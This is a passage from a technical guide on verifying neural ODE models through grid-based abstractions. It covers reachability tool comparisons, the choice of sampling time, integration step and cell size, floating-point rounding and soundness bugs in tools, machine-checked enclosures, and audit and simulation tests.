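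Manzanas Lopez and colleagues judged GoTube much less favourably in the 2022 comparison described earlier. GoTube took 106 seconds on the nonlinear spiral, about twice as long as NNVODE or JuliaReach. On the cart-pole over 2 seconds, it took 3,066 seconds, nearly four times as long as NNVODE and 86 times as long as JuliaReach. It returned no result for the linear spiral. It also produced the largest sets in most cases, and the gap widened on the more complex models.

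The two teams tested different competitors. The GoTube paper doesn't include JuliaReach or CORA, which NNVODE relies on, the tools that did well in the later comparison. Hardware may also explain part of the difference in speed. GoTube follows its samples in parallel and its developers used a GPU, while Manzanas Lopez and colleagues list only a desktop processor. The limited tuning mentioned earlier may matter too, because GoTube's results depend heavily on μ. In 12 dimensions, raising μ from 1.1 to 1.5 multiplies the volume by about 40.

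Two deterministic tools later completed 2 seconds of the cart-pole, which weakens the GoTube paper's claim that state-of-the-art deterministic methods fail on such models. These results don't show whether either tool could reach 10 seconds. Comparing the volumes of two sets is fair only if both contain all the end states, and GoTube's theory doesn't establish this for its own set. Someone building an abstraction usually has a short sampling time, so it makes sense to try the deterministic tools first.

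### Uses in 2025 and 2026

*TubeDAgger* (2025) applies GoTube to imitation learning, in which a system learns a task from an expert. It computes a tube around the states that a learned expert policy visits, to reduce how often the expert has to intervene. Missing a transition matters less here than in verification, because no safety proof depends on including every transition. *TubeDAgger* calls the approach "probabilistically sound" and says it relies partly on Gaussian approximations and randomized smoothing, neither of which appears in GoTube's published algorithm.

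*NNV3* (2026), the successor to NNV 2.0, offers a sampling-based probabilistic mode alongside its sound reachability analysis, and lists neural ODEs among its supported models. Anyone who builds an abstraction with such a tool should record which mode produced each cell's transitions, because a single statistical enclosure makes the whole abstraction's guarantee statistical.

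## Setting the sampling time, integration step and cell size

Building the abstraction requires choosing three easily confused parameters: the sampling time τ of one transition, the reachability tool's internal integration step h, and the cell width η.

With validated integration, the sampling time, integration step and cell size don't affect soundness. A bad choice causes extra transitions, failed runs or a long computation, but it can't lose a transition. With an ordinary solver and no error margin, the integration step h does affect soundness, because it determines the size of the numerical error that the abstraction doesn't account for.

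| Quantity | What a smaller value improves | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| τ | Less growth and wrapping in each transition | More self-loops, and more frequent rounding to whole cells |
| h | Smaller truncation remainder | More steps per cell |
| η | Narrower end sets and a more detailed graph | More cells, exponentially so in the dimension |

The builder isn't always free to choose these values. If the abstraction has to cover a deployed fixed-step solver, the integration step h is part of the model. A digital controller that acts every 0.1 seconds usually fixes the sampling time τ.

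### Halving τ is not the same as halving h

A tool that covers half a time unit in two steps of 0.25 passes the set computed in the first step directly to the second, whereas an abstraction with τ = 0.25 replaces that set with whole cells before the second step.

In the running example, trajectories from [0.5, 0.6] occupy about [0.549, 0.652] after 0.25 time units. An abstraction with τ = 0.25 therefore has transitions from this cell to itself and to [0.6, 0.7]. After a second transition, its paths can be in any of the three cells between 0.5 and 0.8. With τ = 0.5, the exact end set starts at 0.6001, so only the upper two cells can be reached. The shorter sampling time adds a path that stays in the starting cell for half a time unit, which no trajectory does.

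Rounding to whole cells can move each end of a set outwards by almost η in every sampling period, which acts like a velocity error of up to η/τ. For η = 0.1 and τ = 0.5 this error is 0.2, while the maximum speed of trajectories between 0 and 1.29 is 0.208. Doubling τ halves the velocity error without adding cells. Halving η has the same effect but multiplies the number of cells by 2ⁿ.

### How fast neighbouring trajectories separate

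Trajectories that start in the same cell may spread apart, which limits the benefit of a long τ. In one dimension, if f′ ≤ λ everywhere between two trajectories, the gap between them grows by a factor of at most e^(λτ) in time τ.

In the running example, the one-sided rate λ = 0.5 bounds the growth of a cell of width 0.1 to 0.1e^0.25 ≈ 0.128 in half a time unit. The Lipschitz constant L = 1 gives a bound of 0.165, because it bounds the magnitude of f′ and so treats contraction as expansion. If the builder computes the one-sided rate separately for each cell, the bound can even be smaller than the original cell. For example, trajectories from [1.5, 1.6] stay above 1.4, where f′ is at most −0.676, so their end set is at most 0.071 wide.

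Reissig and colleagues generalise this to n dimensions with a growth bound, a function that takes the distance between two starting states in each coordinate and bounds these distances after time τ. Their matrix formula, given earlier for systems with inputs, keeps the signs of the diagonal derivatives for the same reason. *Symbolic Abstractions for Nonlinear Control Systems via Feedback Refinement Relation* (2020) instead uses a scalar factor e^(Lτ), which is simpler but can be looser.

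### Estimating the number of successors

An interval of width w, placed at random on a grid of width η, touches 1 + w/η cells on average. For a box in n dimensions, the averages multiply:

expected successors = (1 + w₁/η₁)(1 + w₂/η₂)…(1 + w_n/η_n).

*Optimized State Space Grids for Abstractions* (Weber, Rungger and Reissig, 2017) derived this estimate for abstractions built from growth bounds. For these abstractions, the widths are w = e^(Lτ)η + 2v, where L is the growth matrix and v is the part of the half-width that comes from disturbances.

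We can check the formula against an abstraction published by Peper and colleagues, which uses 100 × 100 cells for a two-dimensional linear system. One step maps each square cell to a tilted square whose bounding box is 1.1 cells wide. The formula predicts 2.1² = 4.41 successors per cell, and they measured 4.07. About 8% of the images fall outside the abstracted region, which is enough to account for the difference.

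By this estimate, a loose growth bound matters more in higher dimensions. Increasing the factor from 1.28 to 1.65 raises the expected number of successors from 2.3 to 2.6 in one dimension, but from 142 to 345 in six.

Smaller cells don't reduce this number, because the end set shrinks at most in proportion to the cell. They can even increase it, since the disturbance term 2v stays the same while η falls. There is therefore little reason to make cells much narrower than the errors that the builder has to add.

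The cells needn't be cubes. Weber and colleagues fix the volume of a cell and choose its proportions to minimise the expected number of transitions, which becomes a convex problem after a change of variables. For the oscillator dx/dt = y, dy/dt = −9x with τ = 0.25, the growth bound gives square cells 12.2 successors on average. Making the cells three times as wide in y as in x reduces this to 9.7 with the same number of cells.

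### Choosing τ from the distance moved

Comparing the distance moved in one sampling period τ with the cell width η helps predict self-loops. If the velocity in some coordinate keeps its sign and has magnitude at least v throughout the cell's tube, and vτ > η in that coordinate, every trajectory has left the cell by time τ. If no coordinate changes by more than η/2 in that time, the trajectory from the cell's centre is still inside the cell, so a sound abstraction must have the self-loop.

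The table shows both effects of τ in the running example. The second column gives the number of cells that still touch their own exact end set. The columns after it give the expected number of successors per cell, calculated first from the average width of the exact end sets and then from each of the two growth bounds.

| τ | Cells with a self-loop, of 40 | Successors, exact | Successors, λ = 0.5 | Successors, L = 1 |
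|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 36 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| 0.5 | 26 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| 1 | 10 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 3.7 |
| 2 | 6 | 1.7 | 3.7 | 8.4 |

As τ grows, the exact end sets get narrower on average because most trajectories in this model converge, but the computed bounds get wider. The difficulty with a long τ here therefore comes mainly from the tool. Near the unstable equilibrium at 0, the exact sets widen too.

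Four of the self-loops remain for any τ because their cells contain an equilibrium. The other two at τ = 2 are on [1.3, 1.4] and [−1.4, −1.3], where the state moves slowly towards ±1.29 and takes about 3.5 time units to leave.

A reasonable first guess is τ = 2η/v, where v is a typical speed in the part of the region relevant to the claim. In the running example this gives τ = 1, which removes most of the loops. The builder should then check that e^(λτ) stays below about 2. If it doesn't, smaller cells allow a shorter τ.

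### Removing the loops that remain

Peper and colleagues give a deterministic test for whether every trajectory eventually leaves a cell. The test starts with the whole cell, encloses its end set, and keeps only the part inside the cell. It then repeats these steps on what remains. If nothing is left after some number of rounds, no trajectory can stay in the cell for that many sampling periods.

For the cell [0.1, 0.2] with τ = 0.5, the first round leaves about [0.128, 0.2] and the second leaves [0.163, 0.2]. The next end set starts at 0.208, so the third round leaves nothing.

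*Model Based Synthesis of Control Software from System Level Formal Specifications* (2011) uses a drift test, which computes the smallest and largest change in each coordinate over only the steps that start and end in the cell. If some coordinate always rises or always falls in these steps, the state must eventually leave the cell. In the cell [0.1, 0.2], every such step raises the state by at least 0.028, so no trajectory can take four of them in a row.

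Deleting a cell's loop after either test removes consecutive repeats of that cell from the abstraction's paths. A trajectory that spends three sampling instants in A and then enters B now matches the path A → B. Claims about which cells the state visits, and in what order, still carry over, but claims that count sampling periods or use the "next" operator don't.

A few self-loops can prevent a checker from verifying many safe cells. In Peper and colleagues' model of a steered vehicle, with 216,000 cells and polytope enclosures, only 0.5% of cells had a self-loop, but removing these loops raised the share of truly safe starting cells that the checker could verify from 19.5% to 40.1%. With looser box enclosures, removing self-loops raised the share only from 19.2% to 19.6%. The polytopes took 162 seconds to compute, compared with 9 for the boxes, and reduced the number of successors by only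 9%, so the successor count alone would have understated their benefit.

### Different sampling times in one abstraction

A single sampling time τ may not suit any part of the state space well. *Agile Temporal Discretization for Symbolic Optimal Control* tested this on a vehicle that had to cross a maze. With τ fixed at 0.2, 0.4 or 0.5 seconds, the abstraction contained no controller that could cross the maze. With τ fixed at 0.3 seconds, it contained a controller guaranteed to cross within 138.6 seconds. When the controller could choose among all four times at each step, the guaranteed time fell to 97.2 seconds. On a pendulum, using five sampling times together worked, although none of them worked alone.

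Verification has no controller to choose the sampling time, but the builder can assign each cell its own τ. The safety argument still works, because we can follow the trajectory from a state in cell A for A's sampling time and look up the cell it has reached. The sampling instants then depend on the path, so a claim about all times needs the tube of each cell. *Lazy Abstraction-Based Control for Safety Specifications* (2018) uses several layers of abstraction, each with its own sampling time and cell size.

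### Where the width of an end set comes from

When an abstraction has too many transitions, it helps to know which part of the computed width is to blame before changing anything.

| Part of the width | How to measure it | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| True spread | Simulate many states from the cell with an accurate solver and measure the box around their end points | Smaller η; shorter τ if trajectories separate |
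| Truncation remainder | Raise the order at the same h until the width stops changing, and take the drop | Higher order or smaller h |
| Inflation | Known, since the builder adds it | Smaller h for solver error; a better model for model error; shorter τ |
| Wrapping and dependency | Whatever is left | Rotated boxes or Taylor models; splitting the cell; shorter τ |

Sampling slightly underestimates the true spread, but this is harmless because the estimate is used only for diagnosis. Raising the order isolates truncation error better than reducing h, because a smaller h also changes how often the tool wraps the set.

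For the cell [0.4, 0.5] with τ = 0.5, one second-order Taylor step, and a margin for a model error of δ = 0.01, the computed interval is about 0.131 wide. The true spread is 0.1095, truncation adds 0.0082, and the margin adds 0.0130, or 0.0065 on each side. Wrapping adds nothing because the example is one-dimensional.

By the formula for successors, an extra width e in one direction adds e/η to the expected number of cells in that direction. Truncation therefore adds 0.08 successors and the margin adds 0.13. A third-order step would reduce the truncation part to about 0.0013. Replacing L = 1 with the one-sided rate 0.5 in the margin formula reduces the margin from 0.0065 to 0.0057 on each side, with no drawback. Reducing the margin further requires a smaller δ or a shorter τ.

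In the pendulum, wrapping is the larger problem. After half a time unit, the rotated square touches 4.7 cells on average, its bounding box touches 5.6, and the box from repeated wrapping in many small steps touches 7.0. Smaller cells don't help, because the system is linear and all three sets shrink in proportion to the cells. Halving η would give four times as many cells, each with as many successors as before.

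### Cells and hours

A grid has (range/η)ⁿ cells if every coordinate has the same range. With 40 cells per axis, it has 1,600 cells in two dimensions, 64,000 in three and 4.1 billion in six. The computing time is roughly the number of cells times the time one run takes, which grows with the number of integration steps, τ/h.

For a single run with a horizon of 0.5 on the five-dimensional attractor, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues measured 1.3 seconds with NNVODE, 1.9 with JuliaReach and 13.6 with GoTube. At those rates, 10,000 cells would take about 3.6, 5.3 and 38 hours respectively on one machine, and GoTube's results would still be only statistical.

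These figures could be too high or too low. GoTube took 42.4 seconds for a horizon of 2.5 and 140.2 for a horizon of 10, which suggests that six seconds or more of each run is fixed overhead. A program that incurs this overhead only once for the whole grid would be considerably faster. But a real cell may be wider than the starting sets in the test and need smaller steps or splitting.

The larger problem is that 10,000 cells give only about six per axis in five dimensions. Forty per axis would take NNVODE more than four years. On the 12-dimensional cart-pole, a grid with two cells per axis is too coarse to prove much, yet it already has 4,096 cells. At the measured 67.9 seconds per cell for a horizon of 0.1, it would take 77 hours.

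Memory can run out first, since the list of transitions quickly outgrows a computer's working memory, as Majumdar and colleagues note. Six dimensions with 40 cells per axis and 142 successors per cell would give about 580 billion transitions, or 2.3 terabytes at four bytes each. If the enclosures are boxes, the program needs to store only the first and last successor index along each axis, which takes 49 gigabytes.

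To check a safety claim, the program can avoid much of this work by enclosing only the cells that the search reaches from the initial cells.

### Validated integration on graphics processors

Each cell's enclosure can be computed independently, so the work divides almost perfectly among processors. If each run used only one core, eight cores would reduce NNVODE's estimated 3.6 hours to about 27 minutes.

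A graphics processor allows much more parallelism, because it applies the same program to thousands of boxes at once. Auer and colleagues built what they believe is the first validated solver of this kind that computes tight enclosures. It takes fourth-order Runge–Kutta steps and adds an interval bound on the truncation error, evaluated over a rough box that passes the Picard test. A second version also uses the mean-value form to reduce wrapping.

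They tested it on the Van der Pol oscillator up to time 3, with a starting interval split into many pieces and a fixed step of 0.01:

| Solver | 4,096 pieces | 16,384 pieces | Time at which the enclosure became useless, with 4,096 pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 12 ms | 35 ms | 4.9 |
| Mean-value version | 45 ms | 142 ms | 16.8 |

DynIbex, an established validated solver, took 215 seconds on an ordinary processor without splitting the starting interval or computing in parallel. Its enclosure lasted beyond time 40. It took 64 seconds with the interval split into 16 pieces and eight cores running. Auer and colleagues caution against comparing the running times directly, since DynIbex doesn't use the graphics processor. Still, the mean-value version needed less than 9 microseconds per piece for 300 steps on a graphics card released in 2014.

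For an abstraction, the pieces would be cells instead of parts of one starting set. The program would hardly change, but the enclosures would be looser. The 4,096 pieces were about 0.00005 wide in one coordinate and had no width in the other, so a cell 0.1 wide in both is a much harder input. The fixed step keeps the processor's threads synchronized, but the computation fails for any cell that needs a shorter step, and the builder would have to rerun that cell elsewhere.

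The truncation bound needs derivatives of f up to the fourth order. Auer and colleagues prepared these outside the solver because automatic differentiation with intervals is still inefficient on graphics processors. Preparing them separately is manageable for an equation with two short lines, but much less so for a network with hundreds of neurons. The recurrence for the Taylor coefficients of tanh layers might be easier to adapt, since it needs only sums and products once the program has evaluated tanh. DiffReach already handles networks on this hardware, but its bounds leave out rounding error.

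## Checking rounding, software and the finished abstraction

The proofs in the earlier sections use real numbers, but the programs that build an abstraction use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of binary digits, so the processor rounds the result of each operation. If rounding moves the upper end of an enclosure down or the lower end up, the enclosure may no longer contain the end set, and the abstraction can lose a transition.

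In the running example, the end set of [0.4, 0.5] extends only about 0.0001 past 0.6. Half-precision numbers near 0.6 are about 0.0005 apart, so a single rounding error can exceed this overlap. In single precision, the usual format on graphics processors, it would take about 4,000 rounding errors in the same direction to exceed it, and in double precision over two trillion.

Double precision therefore makes this particular loss very unlikely. But a large grid has some smaller overlaps. If a million end-set boundaries fall at random on a grid of width 0.1, the smallest overlap is likely to be about 10⁻⁷, the size of three or four single-precision rounding errors.

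### Outward rounding

The remedy is to round every lower end down and every upper end up. Rounded this way to three decimals, the end set [0.4906, 0.6001] becomes [0.490, 0.601]. Rounding to the nearest value would give [0.491, 0.600], which leaves out states at both ends.

Most processors let a program choose the rounding direction for basic arithmetic. For hardware that doesn't, such as older graphics processors, *Interval arithmetic with fixed rounding mode* (Rump, Ogita and colleagues, 2016) gives formulas that simulate interval operations with a single rounding mode. Multiple-precision libraries such as GNU MPFR also let the program choose the number of digits. With more digits, rounding widens the intervals less, but the result is a proven bound only if the program also rounds outwards.

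A standard library may return a value above or below the true one for functions such as tanh, so the program must widen the result by a proven bound on the library's error. A sampling time of 0.5 is exact in binary but 0.1 is not, so the program must also enclose 0.1 in a small interval. The stored weights need no such interval if the network is defined using exactly those stored values.

Even when the enclosure W is correct, the program can lose a transition when it looks up the cells. Suppose the upper end of W is 0.30000000000000004, the first double-precision number above 0.3. The earlier formula ⌊(hi + 2)/0.1⌋ should give 23, the number of the cell [0.3, 0.4]. In double precision, the sum rounds down to the number stored for 2.3 and the quotient comes out as 22.999999999999996, so the program stops at cell 22 and misses the transition to cell 23. A safer program stores one number for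 each edge, shared by the cells on both sides, and compares W with it directly, because comparing two floating-point numbers involves no rounding.

### Which tools include rounding

CORA, which NNVODE and TNODEV use for nonlinear models, ignored rounding errors in its 2016 version, including in its new interval arithmetic (Althoff and Grebenyuk, *Implementation of Interval Arithmetic in CORA 2016*). DiffReach also ignores rounding errors.

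Other tools aim to account for rounding error. *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues, 2025) describes the entrants in an annual comparison of reachability tools. Ariadne, a C++ library, controls rounding in all its operations. DynIbex includes round-off in its error bounds, and JuliaReach relies on rigorous interval bounds. The entry for CORA doesn't mention rounding.

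However, a tool's design doesn't guarantee that its code is correct. Qian and Platzer found that two well-known tools produced wrong enclosures for the one-line model dx/dt = x², which has an exact solution (*Proof Checking Continuous Reachability*, 2026).

- They ran Flow* from the interval [7/8, 9/8] for one step of 1/1024. The exact solution from 9/8 passed the computed upper bound by about 1.3 × 10⁻⁷. When they supplied a safety limit that this solution exceeds, Flow* still reported SAFE.
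- They ran the Taylor-model solver that JuliaReach uses from 1 to time 1/8. The exact answer, 8/7, was about 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ above the computed interval.

Both gaps are over a billion times larger than one double-precision rounding error, which suggests bugs in the programs rather than ordinary round-off. The results apply to the versions tested, but anyone building an abstraction with either tool should first run this example on the installed version.

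### Rounding in the deployed network

A claim about the exact flow has to account only for the verifier's own rounding. In deployed software, the network and its solver also round, so the abstraction must cover the states that the software computes. Published attacks on verifiers for image classifiers show what can go wrong when a verifier ignores either source of rounding.

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) attacked MIPVerify, which turns a question about a network into a mixed-integer program and solves it in floating point. They adjusted an image's brightness until MIPVerify only just declared the classification robust, then searched for a nearby image that the deployed network classified differently. They tried 64 images on five implementations of the network and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases.

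CROWN, the verifier inside DiffReach, certified none of the borderline images from the MNIST half of this test, because its bounds are looser. But loose bounds can hide rounding errors without limiting their size, and Jia and Rinard also built a network for which CROWN gave a wrong guarantee.

The order of operations also affects the result. In double precision, evaluating from left to right, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0 but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built such sums into a classifier so that its behaviour depended on the precision or the order of addition. One version classified 98.11% of test images correctly in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic. All eight verifiers they tested missed both the change in precision and the hardest change in the order of addition.

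Exact arithmetic in the verifier doesn't solve this problem. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) reports counterexamples to guarantees from a formally verified certifier that computes with exact fractions. The certifier's correctness proof assumes that the network also computes exactly. For normally trained networks, the counterexamples changed the input only minutely, and a search at the usual perturbation sizes found none. After Murray added large biases that cancel in exact arithmetic, the MNIST network's accuracy barely changed, but 24 of its 9,549 certified images had a counterexample at the usual perturbation size.

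Murray's remedy is to bound the rounding separately and add it to the exact-arithmetic bound. The same approach works for an Euler model. If rounding changes the state by at most σ in each step of length h, the derivation of the Euler error bound gives an extra margin of

(σ/h)(e^(Lτ) − 1)/L.

In the running example, single-precision rounding near 0.6 gives σ ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁸. With h = 0.05 and τ = 0.5, the margin is about 4 × 10⁻⁷. Shorter steps increase the margin because the software rounds more often.

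The value of σ must cover every order of operations that the hardware may use. Szász and colleagues suggest fixing the order and having the verifier follow it exactly. Murray's published theory covers ReLU but not tanh, whose evaluation adds its own rounding error.

### Enclosures with machine-checked proofs

A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof. Researchers have used proof assistants to make ODE enclosures trustworthy, either by proving the solver correct or by checking each result it produces.

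*Tool Presentation* (Immler, 2015) took the first approach with a reachability tool verified in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. The tool combines Runge–Kutta formulas with affine arithmetic, and the proof covers all round-off and discretization errors. The best-known application is to the Lorenz equations, which have three state variables. *A Rigorous ODE Solver and Smale's 14th Problem* (Tucker, 2002) used interval arithmetic with directed rounding to prove that these equations have a strange attractor. *A Verified ODE Solver and the Lorenz Attractor* (Immler, 2018) certified those computations with a verified solver.

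Qian and Platzer took the second approach. An ordinary tool computes the flowpipe and exports its Taylor models, and a program written in the proof assistant Lean then checks them:

1. For each integration step, it verifies the Picard test on the polynomial and its error interval, using floating-point arithmetic with proven error bounds.
2. It verifies that the set at the end of each step lies inside the starting set of the next.
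3. It verifies that the resulting sets satisfy the safety condition.

A theorem in Lean guarantees that whenever the program accepts a flowpipe, the safety claim is true. The user still has to trust Lean's compiler, but not the tool that computed the flowpipe.

The checker accepted all eight flowpipes from Ariadne and rejected all nine from Flow* and JuliaReach. A rejection means that the exported data don't satisfy the conditions of the proof, but the enclosure might still be correct. The largest accepted system was the Laub–Loomis model, a biochemical network with seven state variables. Checking it took between 31 seconds and 10 minutes, depending on the size of the starting set.

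The checker accepts only polynomial equations, and none of its tests was a neural ODE. In principle, though, a tanh network can be rewritten as a polynomial system with one extra variable per neuron. For the running example, setting y = tanh(x) gives

dx/dt = −x + 1.5y and dy/dt = (1 − y²)(−x + 1.5y).

For the cell [0.4, 0.5], y starts between 0.379 and 0.463. This two-dimensional system is within the range of sizes the checker has handled, but a network with a hundred neurons would add a hundred variables. Nobody seems to have published such a check.

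TERA, an open-source Python tool (Iraky and Sogokon, 2026), builds correct rounding into its Taylor models through MPFR, but it has no machine-checked proof. It enclosed the Laub–Loomis model up to time 20 in 13 seconds and has also handled a 12-dimensional quadrotor. It accepts polynomials and functions such as sine and cosine. Iraky and Sogokon list systems with neural controllers as a longer-term goal.

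| Tool | Treatment of rounding | State variables in a tested example | Tested on a neural ODE? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immler's solver | Proved to include it | 3 | Not in these examples |
| Ariadne with the Lean checker | Checked for each result | 7 | Not in these examples |
| TERA | Correct rounding through MPFR | 12 | Not in these examples |
| JuliaReach | Interval bounds, but one tested enclosure was wrong | 12 | Yes |
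| CORA | Ignored in the 2016 version | 12 | Yes |

For now, the tools with the strongest assurance of correctness have little or no track record on neural ODEs. A practical compromise is to build the whole abstraction with a faster tool, then use a more rigorous one to recompute the successors of the cells that the safety proof depends on, which are those reachable from the initial cells in the abstraction. If the rigorous tool finds additional successors, the reachability search has to include them too.

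### An audit in seven steps

Someone who receives a finished abstraction can check it in this order.

1. **Identify the model.** Ask for the equation, the weights, the region and τ, and whether the claim concerns the exact flow, a particular solver or the physical system. Then compute the velocity at a few states with both the deployed software and the verification program. If the values differ by more than rounding, one program may have left out an input scaling or converted the weights to a lower precision.
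2. **Identify the solver.** Record its name, version, order, step rule, tolerances and number format. If an ordinary solver produced any of the bounds, as TNODEV's description suggests for nonlinear models, look for a separate bound on its error.
3. **Trace every error.** List truncation, bounds on the network, model error, the verifier's rounding, the deployed software's rounding and the cell lookup. For each one that applies, find the theorem or the line of code that encloses it. Anything left over belongs in the claim as an assumption.
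4. **Inspect failures and the outside state.** Search for cells with no successors. An abstraction for verification should have none. Then force the reachability tool to fail on one cell and see what the program records. Check that OUT has the transitions that the claim requires.
5. **Check the time between samples.** If the claim covers all times, find where the program compares the tube with the unsafe set. Make sure that it reads the sets for whole time intervals and not those for single instants.
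6. **Compute the joint confidence.** If any enclosure came from sampling, check that the stated confidence applies to all the cells together.
7. **Recompute some cells with a second tool.** Both enclosures should contain the same end set, so they must overlap. If they don't, at least one is wrong.

The last step catches only large errors, since two enclosures can overlap even when both miss part of the end set.

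### Testing by simulation

Simulation offers an independent test of the finished list of transitions. For each cell A:

1. Choose starting states at the corners, on the faces and in the interior.
2. Integrate each one for time τ with an accurate solver.
3. Find the cell B that contains the end point, and look for A → B in the abstraction.
4. If the transition is missing, save the starting state for confirmation.

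Uniform random sampling is a poor way to find missing transitions, because they often involve only a thin slice of the cell. For the move from [0.4, 0.5] to [0.6, 0.7], a tester would need nearly 2,000 random states for a 90% chance of hitting the slice, but testing the endpoint 0.5 reveals the transition immediately. In higher dimensions, an optimizer can search for the starting state whose trajectory ends furthest in the direction of a cell that isn't listed as a successor.

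A sound abstraction has a transition for every move, so one confirmed move without a transition shows that the abstraction is unsound, however rare that move is. The safety property may still be true, since the missing transition might lead only to safe cells, but the proof no longer holds.

Finding no missing move in simulation doesn't prove that the abstraction is sound. As *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) points out, no finite set of simulations can establish a claim about all trajectories. Random samples can at most support the weaker PAC claim described earlier.

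If a simulation shows a transition that the abstraction lacks, and the end point is near a cell edge, the transition needs confirmation because the simulation has its own error. For example, the abstraction built from a single Euler step lacks the transition from [0.4, 0.5] to [0.6, 0.7]. An accurate solver moves 0.5 to about 0.6001, which suggests that the transition is real. But if the solver's error could be as large as 0.001, the exact end point might be below 0.6.

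A validated solver started from the single state 0.5 can settle the question. A third-order Taylor step is slightly too loose, as it was for the cell [0.5, 0.6], but a fourth-order step gives an interval entirely inside [0.6, 0.7], which proves that the abstraction is unsound for the exact flow. An enclosure that spans several cells would also prove this, as long as it touches none of the listed successors.

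The starting state must also lie in the cell. The double-precision number stored for 0.6 is slightly less than 0.6, so it lies in [0.5, 0.6] but not in [0.6, 0.7]. The validated solver should start from the stored number, not the decimal that the program prints.

If the claim is about deployed software, the tester can run that software on the hardware it is deployed on. The abstraction must include the move that the software outputs, so there is no integration error to enclose. If the output can vary between runs, one run that produces a move missing from the abstraction is enough to refute the claim.

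Deleting a few transitions known to be real is also a useful way to check the simulation test itself. If the test doesn't detect the deletions, then finding no missing transitions in the original abstraction is weak evidence that it is sound.
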